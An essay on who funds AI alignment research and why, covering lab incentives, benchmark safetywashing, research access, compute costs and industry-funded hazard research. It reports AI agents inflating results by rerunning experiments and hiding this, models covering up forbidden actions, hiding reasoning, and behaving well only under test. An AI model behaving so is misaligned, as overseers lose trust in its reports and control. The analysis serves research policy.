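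OpenAI gave money to the Alignment Project partly because it thinks that in many useful kinds of research, "labs do not retain a comparative advantage". Its examples include conceptual and theoretical work, and research that would matter if today's methods stopped working.

### Which alignment research pays

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They assigned each paper to one approach and considered what a company could gain from that approach through its reputation, regulation and more useful products. Sorted by appropriability, most of the approaches look like this:

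| Appropriability | Approach | Papers | What the company gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Better human feedback | 31 | A more helpful product and fewer offensive answers, though little so far from debate |
| High | Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Customers in fields where errors are costly |
| High | Honesty | 3 | Fewer false answers |
| Medium | Interpretability | 19 | Ideas for designing models, and a way to attract researchers |
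| Medium | Safety evaluations | 9 | Evidence for regulators and customers |
| Medium | Unlearning dangerous or private information | 2 | Help with complying with privacy law |
| Low | Power-seeking | 3 | Possibly a less capable agent |
| Low | Safety by design, including formal proofs and agent foundations | 2 | Little in the near future |
| Low | Model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned | 1 | Evidence that might be used against it in court |
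| Low | Safety of several AI systems interacting | 0 | Less blame, since nobody may know whose system was at fault |

Three-quarters of the papers are on human feedback, interpretability or robustness to bad inputs. These topics only roughly match the research whose benefits a company can capture for itself. Only three papers are on honesty, though customers would value it, and Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, perhaps because its founders were interested in the subject. The counts also leave out research the companies didn't publish, which probably matters most for robustness, since a published defence can help an attacker.

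Safety evaluations need outside money for a different reason. Companies have good reason to develop tests, but they also benefit if the tests are easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore want governments and philanthropists to support this work no matter how much of it the companies do.

They predicted that companies would continue to neglect model organisms, interactions between AI systems and safety by design. The prediction about model organisms has not held up. Anthropic has since built several deliberately misaligned models, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to test their tool. A company that has to audit its own models needs to practise on some it knows are misaligned. The dataset also contained no papers on control, which means using a model safely even if it may be misaligned. Labs now have an obvious use for control too, because they want AI agents to write their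 code. A funder that sorts research this way should repeat the exercise every year or so.

### When safety scores rise by themselves

A company can also appear to be making progress on alignment when it is only building more capable models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tested how common this was. For each of 26 chat models, it combined the results of 12 general tests into a capability score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. It then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

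| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Accurate answers about long texts, for experiments on oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning | Refusing harmful requests despite trick prompts | −42.8% |
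| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance tests have a correlation of 81.5%. A company could therefore expect a better score on the first four benchmarks from training a larger model, even without any alignment research. On the last three, more capable models did worse, so somebody would have to work to counteract the trend.

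A high correlation suggests that companies will pay for the work anyway, so philanthropists can spend their money on something else. It doesn't mean that the research was worthless, since preference training makes a model more useful and less likely to insult people. The correlations don't show why the rankings matched. Developers with more computing power may also have employed more people to work on alignment.

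The models Ren and colleagues tested are now old, but newer studies have found similar problems. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety property often ranked the models differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a popular bias test, had more in common with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had already criticised Google DeepMind and other developers for presenting BBQ as a measure of safety when the version they used tracks capability. Two years later, BBQ accuracy was often the only bias result that companies reported when they released a model.

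Tests of AI agents can also give misleading scores. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, a test in which a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether each is unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model identifies with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" identifies all of them and is right 52.7% of the time. It scores 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models they tested.

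Llama 3.1 8B appeared to be the safest of 18 models on another benchmark, AgentHarm. It is a small model, and it did very badly at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. The AgentHarm score depends on how much of a harmful task a model completes and doesn't count refusals separately, so a model can look safe because it is too weak to finish the task.

Wang and colleagues had a small sample, and their results show how misleading that can be. With seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm results seemed to have a strong negative correlation, but with 18 the correlation disappeared. Still, if customers can't tell which model is safer, they can't pay extra for it, and a company has less reason to do the research that would make its model safer.

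### Bell Labs and the decline of corporate science

Bell Labs is the usual example of a company doing large-scale basic research. Its parent, AT&T, owned most of the American telephone network and the company that made its equipment. Researchers at Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947, and Claude Shannon published his theory of information there the following year. Work on the transistor moved back and forth between theory and application. Nelson, who studied its history, recounts that the team built an amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted, which led William Shockley to rethink the physics of semiconductors.

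According to Arrow, a monopoly has a weaker incentive to invent. Suppose a monopoly makes $100 million a year and a major invention would raise that to $130 million. The monopoly gains only $30 million, while an outsider who licensed the same invention to a competitive industry could earn up to the full $130 million. But Arrow allowed that the monopoly might be able to keep more of the benefit.

AT&T had that advantage because a better amplifier saved money on a network it owned. Regulators also let it recover research costs through telephone charges, so every subscriber in effect paid a small research tax. Frontier labs have nothing like this. They compete for customers, and no regulator ensures that they recover their research costs.

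Bell's research also became more useful once others could use it freely. In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all its existing patents, about 7,800 of them, royalty-free. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger et al., 2020) compared citations of these patents with citations of other patents that had the same age and technology class and a similar number of earlier citations. After the settlement, other companies' citations of the Bell patents rose by around 17% relative to the comparison group, mostly because of small and young firms. The study found no effect in telecommunications, where AT&T could still shut out competing equipment makers.

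This supports Arrow's claim that privately owned knowledge goes underused. It is weaker evidence about how much research companies choose to do, because the patents in the study already existed.

*The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (2018), by Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi, found that company scientists in a range of industries published less between 1980 and 2006. It also estimated, from companies' stock market values, that the value investors placed on scientific research fell while the value they placed on patents held steady. Companies still wanted inventions but were less willing to do the science behind them.

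In a 2021 follow-up, Arora, Belenzon and Lia Sheer examined about 800,000 corporate publications and whose patents cited them. Companies did more research when their own inventions used it, and less when their rivals' inventions did. This is what the appropriability argument predicts, though the study can't rule out every other explanation.

AI looked like an exception for a while. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and OpenAI, a competitor, built its most successful products on it. According to Strauss and colleagues, AI companies now keep more of their findings to themselves.

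### Research that takes too long

Even if a company could keep all the benefits of its research, it might not want to wait for them. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams looked for this problem in cancer research in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015). A trial of a drug for advanced cancer can be short because the patients don't have long to live. For early cancer, researchers may have to follow patients for many years to learn whether a drug helps them live longer.

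Budish and his co-authors compared the number of trials from 1973 to 2011 across types and stages of cancer. Those with a five-year survival rate ten percentage points higher had about 9% fewer trials. The effect was weaker for publicly funded trials. They estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research.

The wait for survival data seems to be part of the reason early cancers get less research, though they may also offer fewer good research ideas. For blood cancers, regulators often accept earlier signs of success, such as blood counts, and long survival discouraged research much less than it did for other cancers.

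The estimate doesn't carry over directly to AI because AI labs depend much less on patents. Drug companies usually file for patents before their trials, so a long trial uses up years of protection. The result for blood cancers is more useful. Companies were more willing to do long-term research when they had a trusted early measure of success. In alignment, a good early measure might attract as much company money as a subsidy would, but most existing benchmarks aren't good enough.

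### What the labs have done

OpenAI made the best-known promise to support long-term alignment research. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort over those four years.

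OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had already secured in 2023, not a fifth of what it would have later. If the total tripled, the promised amount would be less than 7% of it. OpenAI did not publish a timetable or any way for outsiders to check whether it kept the promise.

In one experiment, the team trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than they are. GPT-4 performed considerably better than the weaker model. But in May 2024 both of the team's leaders left, and OpenAI broke up the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never gave it anything close to 20%.

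OpenAI has continued to do alignment research and may well spend more on it now than it did in 2023, but outsiders can't tell without published figures. The episode mainly shows that a pledge gives little assurance when the company making it can reinterpret it and could use the same computing power for products. A funder that wanted a firmer commitment would ask for a fixed amount each year and an outside auditor.

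Strauss and colleagues looked more broadly at what companies publish. They used a language model to help find and sort 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025, 383 from five companies and 795 from six American universities. Safety made up about a sixth of the companies' papers on generative AI, compared with about an eighth of the universities'. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities. On this evidence, companies do not neglect safety altogether.

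The companies mostly studied models before release, however, and their work was increasingly about alignment and testing. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes issues that arise once people are using a model, such as persuasion, misinformation, medical advice and copyright. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, but the figure was only 6% for universities, where professors don't have products to protect. A shortage of data is probably a large part of the explanation, because companies rarely let outsiders see how people use their models. Many of the missing topics also fall outside alignment in the narrow sense. For alignment itself, the more worrying gap is in theoretical and other long-term work.

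The labs' interpretability teams have recently moved further from such work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives several reasons for Anthropic's shift from trying to fully explain networks to safety work that can be useful within 18 months.

Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's output may miss problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its predecessors at solving tasks without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why. Fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, but tools that translate activations into text are already useful for monitoring.

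These are good safety reasons, and Lindsey doesn't present the change as a commercial decision. The team is also continuing some basic research on how models think and how training affects their behaviour. But a company can capture much more of the benefit from investigating its own product's failures than from developing a full theory of neural networks, so one that cared only about profit might have made much the same change.

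Google DeepMind's team had already made the same change. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues' *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving practical problems and checking progress with experiments. Because both teams made this choice, ambitious reverse-engineering now depends more on outsiders. Delaney and colleagues thought universities might suit interpretability research particularly well, because it produces publishable papers and doesn't always need the largest models.

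Research that the labs have cut back is not automatically worth funding. They may have cut back because the benefits were too distant or too widely shared, in which case outside money would fill a gap. But if they cut back because the research wasn't working, a foundation would be paying for a project that some of its best-informed supporters had given up on. A foundation could start by asking the researchers who left the programme what they would have done with another ten years.

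## Does the work need the companies' models and computing power?

Outsiders can take over research that the labs have dropped only if they have the models and computing power it requires. When OpenAI announced its grant to the Alignment Project in February 2026, it argued that frontier labs are in a "unique position" to do alignment research that depends on frontier models and a lot of computing power, and that independent researchers often find such work difficult. It conceded that labs have no such advantage in other alignment research. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI did not say how much alignment research falls into each category.

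### Four different needs

Some of what a project needs is available only from a company, while other things are for anyone to rent or download.

| What a project may need | A question that calls for it | What outsiders can use instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | Which internal pattern goes with a false statement? | Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, such as Alibaba's Qwen |
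| Training data and history | When did a model pick up a prejudice, and from which texts? | Small open models such as Pythia, whose developers published the data and 154 saved copies from each training run |
| Compute, the processing power to train, run and study models | Does a problem get worse as models get larger? | Rented chips |
| Unreleased models | Does the next model hide its aims? | Nothing, unless the company agrees |

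Open-weight models are good substitutes for the companies' closed models for some questions. A researcher who wants to know how networks represent an idea can look for the same pattern in several open-weight models of different sizes. If all of them have it, closed models probably do too, since most language models have broadly similar designs.

Other problems appear only in capable models. A model can't behave well only during tests unless it can recognise a test. A model too weak to do that will look honest, and a researcher who has only weak models may conclude that there is no problem. Researchers can train a weak model to fake good behaviour and then try to catch it, but success shows only that their method finds a fault they planted. A fault that arose by itself in a stronger model might look different inside. Researchers working on these problems need either a frontier model or an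 open-weight model that is nearly as capable.

### What each level of access allows

A company can give outsiders some access to a closed model without handing it over. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the kinds of access in the table below. The experiments in the last column are examples.

| Access | What the researcher can do | An experiment that needs it |
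| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the answers | Ask the same question as two users with opposite opinions, and see whether the answer changes |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability of each next word | Measure how likely the model is to give an answer it almost never gives |
| De facto white-box | Run any procedure on the model, but not copy the weights | Suppress the internal pattern that goes with "this is a test", and see whether the model behaves worse |
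| White-box | Also copy the weights | Repeat an experiment after the company has withdrawn the model |
| Outside-the-box | Read the training data, code, documents and internal test results | Trace a bad habit to the examples that taught it |

Grey-box access can make rare replies much easier to measure than black-box access does. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous reply once in a million attempts. A researcher who can only send prompts would need about three million attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A researcher who can also see the probability the model assigns to each word can multiply these together and get the probability of the whole reply in one pass. This covers only that exact wording, though, and the model may have many ways of saying the same thing.

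De facto white-box access permits nearly everything an interpretability researcher would want. It also allows researchers to fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, for instance to find out whether it still has a dangerous ability that its refusals hide. They can also use gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output, to work out which change to a prompt would make the model misbehave, whereas someone with black-box access has to guess.

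Copying the weights makes the researcher more independent, though it adds no new technique. If an experiment runs on the company's machines, the company may be able to see what the researcher is looking for. It can also end the arrangement, and the researcher can then continue only with a copy of the weights.

Outside-the-box access, such as access to a company's documents, is separate from the levels of access to the model itself, because someone who has all the documents may still be unable to send the model a single prompt. Tracing a model's habit to its source may take both kinds of access, plus enough compute to retrain the model without the training examples suspected of causing the habit.

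The names of these levels aren't standard. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts fine-tuning on the researcher's own data as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues say it requires at least de facto white-box access. The 2026 paper also notes that black-box access can include a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, with its input and output filters turned off. This helps because testers of the ordinary product often can't tell whether the model refused a harmful request or a filter blocked it. A funder negotiating access for its researchers should list the operations they need, since "grey-box access" could mean very different things.

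### Why not settle for prompts?

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should get at least black-box access. With it, they can repeat their tests cheaply, use them on any kind of AI system, and see how the system actually behaves. An interpretability tool can mislead its user about what a model is doing, whereas a harmful answer is direct evidence that the model can produce one.

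Casper and colleagues reply that testers find only the failures they think to look for. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. A further problem for alignment is models that behave well only during tests. More prompts won't expose these models unless some pass for real use.

Companies have reasons to refuse deeper access to their models. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes how hard it is to give outsiders enough access while meeting developers' concerns about theft and misuse. Someone who steals a model's weights has a product that may have cost billions of dollars, and can train away its refusals. Casper and colleagues suggest letting researchers run procedures remotely without holding the weights, or having them work in a secure room, under contracts like those that auditors sign in other industries.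 These measures would deal with most of the risk of theft, but they would not reduce a company's reluctance to have outsiders find something embarrassing.

### How much computing the experiments use

Compute is easier to buy than access, and many alignment experiments need less of it than the size of the labs' budgets suggests. Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (each of the numbers that make up its weights) for every token, or piece of a word, that it reads. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens therefore takes

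6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 4.2 × 10^19 operations.

An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, so the job takes one chip about 29 hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that costs about $90. Training the same model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens takes 150,000 times as much compute and costs about $13 million.

The largest published interpretability projects fall in between. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of tools for reading the activations of its open-weight Gemma 2 models. DeepMind estimated that the project took a little over a fifth of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3, or about 6.3 × 10^22 operations, which would take around 44,000 GPU-hours on H100s.

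Two tests of AI agents suggest roughly how much computing power it takes to develop a new training method, which is similar work whether or not the aim is alignment. In the test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI allowed each agent 3,000 GPU-hours. OpenRSI, a project building a benchmark for AI research agents, lists 20,864 H100-hours for one run of a task that improves a Qwen model after its initial training.

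| Work | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proving a theorem by hand | 0 | $0 |
| Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens | 29 | $90 |
| One agent's attempt in Epoch AI's test | 3,000 | $9,000 |
| One run of OpenRSI's task | 20,864 | $63,000 |
| Gemma Scope | 44,000 | $130,000 |
| Training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch | 4.4 million | $13 million |

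These costs are for single runs, and real projects include many failed ones. Preference training also costs more than the $90 example suggests, because the model has to generate answers as well as train on them. But even fifty attempts at the fine-tuning job would cost about $4,500, far less than the salary of the person running them. Outsiders are priced out mainly when a question requires training large models from scratch, perhaps several times with different data.

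Working at a lab does not guarantee enough compute, as OpenAI's superalignment team found. An outside group with its own budget has less compute in total, but product teams cannot take that compute away.

### What outsiders can get

The Alignment Project offers researchers computing resources as well as grants, which OpenAI says typically range from £50,000 to £1 million. The UK government launched the project with up to £5 million of cloud credits from Amazon. If all 60 projects took an equal share, each would get about $110,000 in credits, enough for 37,000 GPU-hours at $3 an hour. That is close to the compute used for Gemma Scope, and many of the theorists won't want their share. But the whole £5 million would cover only half of one training run for the 70-billion-parameter model.

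Nvidia's commitment to British research is much larger. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) reports that Nvidia will provide $50 million of computing a year for five years. The main recipients are a research lab led by Oxford, a project led by University College London, and Imperial College London. At $3 per chip per hour, the annual amount would keep about 1,900 chips running continuously.

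EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) describes Nvidia's commitment as capacity that British cloud companies will supply, so the recipients can't spend it as they like. In mid-October Nvidia had not settled which companies would supply it or on what terms. The recipients will still need someone else to pay their staff. The work also includes the security of open models and robotics, so only part of it will be alignment research. $50 million is about what Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in half a day.

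Governments run research computers too. The state agency UK Research and Innovation funded Isambard-AI, a computer at the University of Bristol with about 5,000 Nvidia chips, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Unveils New UK Partnerships at London Tech Week*. Researchers in many fields share it. In the United States, the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource gives academics time on computers owned by government agencies and companies.

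*After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten schemes open to academic or nonprofit researchers in September 2026. Six belonged to frontier labs, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for outside researchers. Applicants could generally find out whether they were eligible, but six of the ten schemes didn't state how long the access would last. Seven didn't report whether anyone had used the access or what had come of it.

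Lavinda also tracked her own award. A provider gave her a workspace for 25 people, but her university's rules required its computing department to review even free AI tools. She asked for approval, got an automatic receipt, and had heard nothing more after 18 days. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one university and her research is in chemistry, not alignment. But it suggests that a funder that gives universities compute could make an inexpensive improvement by asking them to approve the project before the award period starts.

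The kind of access on offer is a more serious limit. The schemes mostly provide credits, which pay for computing or for prompts to a model, or seats, which let people use a finished product. Credits and seats help with black-box experiments and with work on open-weight models, but they don't give researchers access to the internals of a closed frontier model or to an unreleased model.

### Could researchers share a model as they share a telescope?

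Physicists and astronomers have long worked with instruments that no university could afford. NASA runs the Hubble Space Telescope with European partners, and astronomers anywhere can apply to use it. Panels of astronomers rank the proposals without knowing who wrote them, and those selected use the telescope for free. The US Department of Energy runs X-ray sources in a similar way. Scientists who will publish their results use the machines for free, while a company that wants to keep its results secret pays the full cost.

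This is a good model for compute because a public computer can serve hundreds of groups, none of which needs it all year, and outside experts can decide who gets time. Free use in return for publication would also suit alignment research, since other people benefit from the research only if they can read the results.

This arrangement works less well for frontier models. NASA has no commercial stake in what astronomers discover. An AI company owns both the instrument and the thing researchers want to study, and it may lose customers or face lawsuits because of what they find. A company might be happy to let an independent panel choose which projects get time on its model, but much less happy if the panel chose the projects most likely to find fault with it.

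Another difference is security, because a visitor could leave with a copy of a model but not of a telescope. Models also go out of date much faster. Hubble has been in orbit since 1990, but a frontier model may fall behind its successors within months, so a panel that meets once a year would often award time on an outdated model.

A government could avoid the conflict of interest by training its own frontier model for research. Governments have funded scientific instruments on this scale. The James Webb Space Telescope cost about $10 billion, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's training costs in 2025. But the telescope's cost was spread over more than twenty years, and a government would have to keep paying for new models to stay near the frontier. It would also add another developer to the race. Secure access to the companies' models would cost far less, but the companies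 would have to agree to it or be required by law to provide it.

### When AI does the research

AI agents can now write code, run experiments and attempt proofs, so a research group can grow by running more agents as well as by hiring more people. This moves much of the cost from salaries to compute. Suppose a researcher costs $500,000 a year and supervises twenty agents that work around the clock, each using $10 of tokens an hour. The agents would cost about $1.75 million a year (20 × $10 × 8,760 hours), three and a half times as much as the researcher.

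Irving's nonprofit, Resolution, plans to work this way. It wants 40 to 80 staff within two years and expects most of its impact to come from successful automation, "which means lots of tokens". It will also need chips for small and medium-sized experiments, but plans no large training runs. $52 million of its grant depends partly on its computing needs.

Automation could help outsiders compete. Resolution points to a shortage of experienced people to found new organisations, which limits how much money funders can usefully give. If agents do more of the work, a foundation can get more research from the same few experts, and a small group of theorists can test ideas that would once have needed a team of engineers.

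But the labs would probably benefit more than outsiders. They run their own models at cost, while outsiders pay the retail price. If that price is twice the cost, a lab gets twice as many agents for the same money. The labs also use their best models first, so outsiders, who might already want to study unreleased models, would also need them to keep up with the labs.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, has measured how much a newer model helps with one research task. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The task had an easily measured goal, and the gain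 may not carry over to choosing a research question. If it did, a lab that kept its best model to itself for six months would have a considerable head start in alignment as well as in its other work.

Resolution expects access to the labs' models to be a problem. Labs may hold back their best models for long periods, and may share them only with organisations that have invested heavily in security. A lab may also not be free to share a model because someone else has a say in who gets it. Resolution gives this as one reason for being large, since it can spread the cost of good security over many projects, which smaller nonprofits and most university departments could not easily do.

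An independent group that relies on AI companies' coding agents also buys its most important tools from companies it may need to criticise. Resolution, for example, plans to use OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. A group can reduce this dependence by using several suppliers, including open-weight models that it runs itself, but the open-weight models may do research more slowly.

### What automation could not yet do

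More agents don't help if their results are wrong. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a way of improving a language model after its initial training. It compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. The agents had no internet access and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results themselves.

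By a generous measure, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. But it made training much slower, and with equal training time it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

Both models nevertheless reported better results than they had achieved. They repeatedly ran nearly identical experiments and kept the best scores. If a useless method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. The models' notes showed that they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol did not mention them.

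Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the human method in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, and still fell short of the original. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly concludes from two case studies that agents make progress where success is easy to verify but cannot yet handle open-ended research. These limits may not last, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that the relevant abilities were improving fast and getting harder to measure.

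For now, somebody has to check the agents' work, which limits how much a lab can gain by running more of them. If a researcher can properly check two results a week and the agents produce forty, the other thirty-eight aren't of much use. Checking is harder in alignment research because there is often no single score to look at. For example, an agent may report a new way to detect deception that works only on the examples it tried.

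Resolution is betting that theory will make the checking easier. AI systems have settled well-known mathematical questions, including Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and a proof is often easier to check than a long series of experiments. Researchers can then test a theory's predictions on real models, which gives them a second, different way to catch mistakes. But someone still has to choose the right definitions and decide which theorems matter. Resolution thinks today's models are worse at this than the best human researchers, and it isn't confident that automation will work in time.

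If the bet succeeds, an independent group with good theorists could do well with far less compute than a lab. Resolution could have avoided the problem of access by joining a lab, but decided against it because it thinks most of the labs' safety research is concentrated on too few approaches, and that outsiders can speak out more forcefully if they find that alignment is harder than people hope. It will still need the labs' cooperation at the end. It says that no independent nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how deep learning works at the frontier.

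## What happens when an industry pays for research on its own hazards?

A frontier lab is well placed to find dangerous flaws in its own models, but it has the most to lose by publishing them. Cigarette makers, drug companies and food companies have long paid for research on harm from their own products, and their record suggests what can go wrong.

A company that pays for research can bias it in four ways. It can steer researchers towards other questions and away from the one about the hazard. It can influence a study's design, for instance by making the study too small to detect a harm. It can decide which results to publish, and when. It can influence how a paper describes its results, so that the summary is more favourable than the data. These problems need different remedies, because peer reviewers may catch an overstated summary but never see a study that nobody submitted or that nobody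 ran.

### The Council for Tobacco Research

In 1952 *Reader's Digest* told its huge American readership about studies linking smoking to lung cancer. Two years later the cigarette companies bought full-page advertisements in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with anyone protecting the public's health. They also set up a body, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, to pay independent scientists to study tobacco and health. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, John Hill, who ran a public relations firm, had persuaded the companies' chief executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it.

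By 1986 the council could truthfully say that it had spent more than $130 million and that this funding had produced nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) accept in *The Grey Hoodie Project* that much of this research was good. But most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers usually decided what to fund, and they turned down proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. They funded basic cancer science and research on other possible causes of lung disease, such as keeping pet birds. In a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that had taken the council's grants.

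The council could leave a cancer biologist completely free because nothing the biologist found was likely to settle whether cigarettes kill people. This complicates the view that basic research is safe from a funder's influence.

Tobacco companies used a similar method on second-hand smoke. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* describes how Philip Morris blamed children's breathing problems on damp, infections, heredity and gas cookers. The industry's Center for Indoor Air Research then funded asthma studies that played down the role of smoke in inner-city homes. Damp can make asthma worse, so a collection of such studies could mislead even if every study in it were honest.

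Public funding does not always keep an industry from shaping research on its own hazards. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* recounts how the US National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies to help plan its search for a less hazardous cigarette. The institute lacked the companies' knowledge of the product and needed them to put any results into practice. Both reasons were sensible and would apply to AI companies today. But the programme's main goal, a safe cigarette, assumed that people would go on smoking.

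The clearest documents on study design come from Philip Morris, one of the council's funders. In 1994 the company's lawyers commissioned a report from six toxicologists, who concluded that cigarette ingredients "are not hazardous under the conditions of use". Philip Morris scientists later tested 333 additives in a programme called Project MIX. *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives. Philip Morris' Project Mix Reconsidered* uses documents from lawsuits to show that, after early results pointed to higher toxicity, the scientists changed the analysis to report toxic chemicals per milligram of smoke particles instead of per cigarette.

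Suppose an additive raises the particles in one cigarette's smoke from 10 to 12 milligrams, and a carcinogen from 100 to 120 nanograms. The smoker inhales 20% more of the carcinogen, but the published table shows no change because it reports the amount per milligram of particles, which is still 10 nanograms. The animal experiments also used few rats, which made them less likely to detect a real effect.

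In the early 1970s the physician Freddy Homburger used the council's money to expose hamsters to smoke, and found cancer of the larynx. By his later account, the council had turned his grant into a contract so that it could control publication. Its representatives then pressed him to avoid the word "cancer", and warned that he would never get another penny if he didn't. Homburger refused, and his funding ended.

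Outsiders know all this mainly because courts forced the companies to hand over their files. A 1998 legal settlement dissolved the council, and a 2006 verdict barred American tobacco companies from reviving it in another form, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*. The industry may not have changed much. In *Keep it a secret*, Braznell, Laurence and colleagues (2024) examined 24 leaked documents from 2012 to 2020 and argued that Philip Morris International and its Japanese affiliate were still exploiting science for profit.

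### What drug trials show

Tobacco is an extreme case, because the companies privately accepted that their product was deadly. Drug companies, by contrast, sell products that mostly do some good. They also pay for many trials that resemble trials paid for by others, and most reports name the funder, so researchers can compare the two groups of trials.

Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. They wrote the review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The ratios below compare how often something occurred in company-sponsored studies with how often it occurred in the rest.

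| Feature of the study | Ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Results favour the treatment's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions favour the treatment | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the treatment | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

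A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of 100 independent trials favoured a drug, about 64 of 100 company trials would. The figures for harms are too uncertain to show a difference. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* describes an earlier version of the review, which found that company-sponsored studies were less likely to report harms. The newer figures give that finding less support.

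Standard measures of quality did not explain the more favourable results. The company studies were about as good as the others at assigning patients at random and keeping track of them, and better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got which treatment. But even a well-run trial can favour a company's drug if it compares the drug with too low a dose of a rival's. Companies can also leave disappointing trials unpublished. A more innocent explanation is that companies mostly pay for large trials of drugs that already look promising. All three could contribute, but the review doesn't show how much each does.

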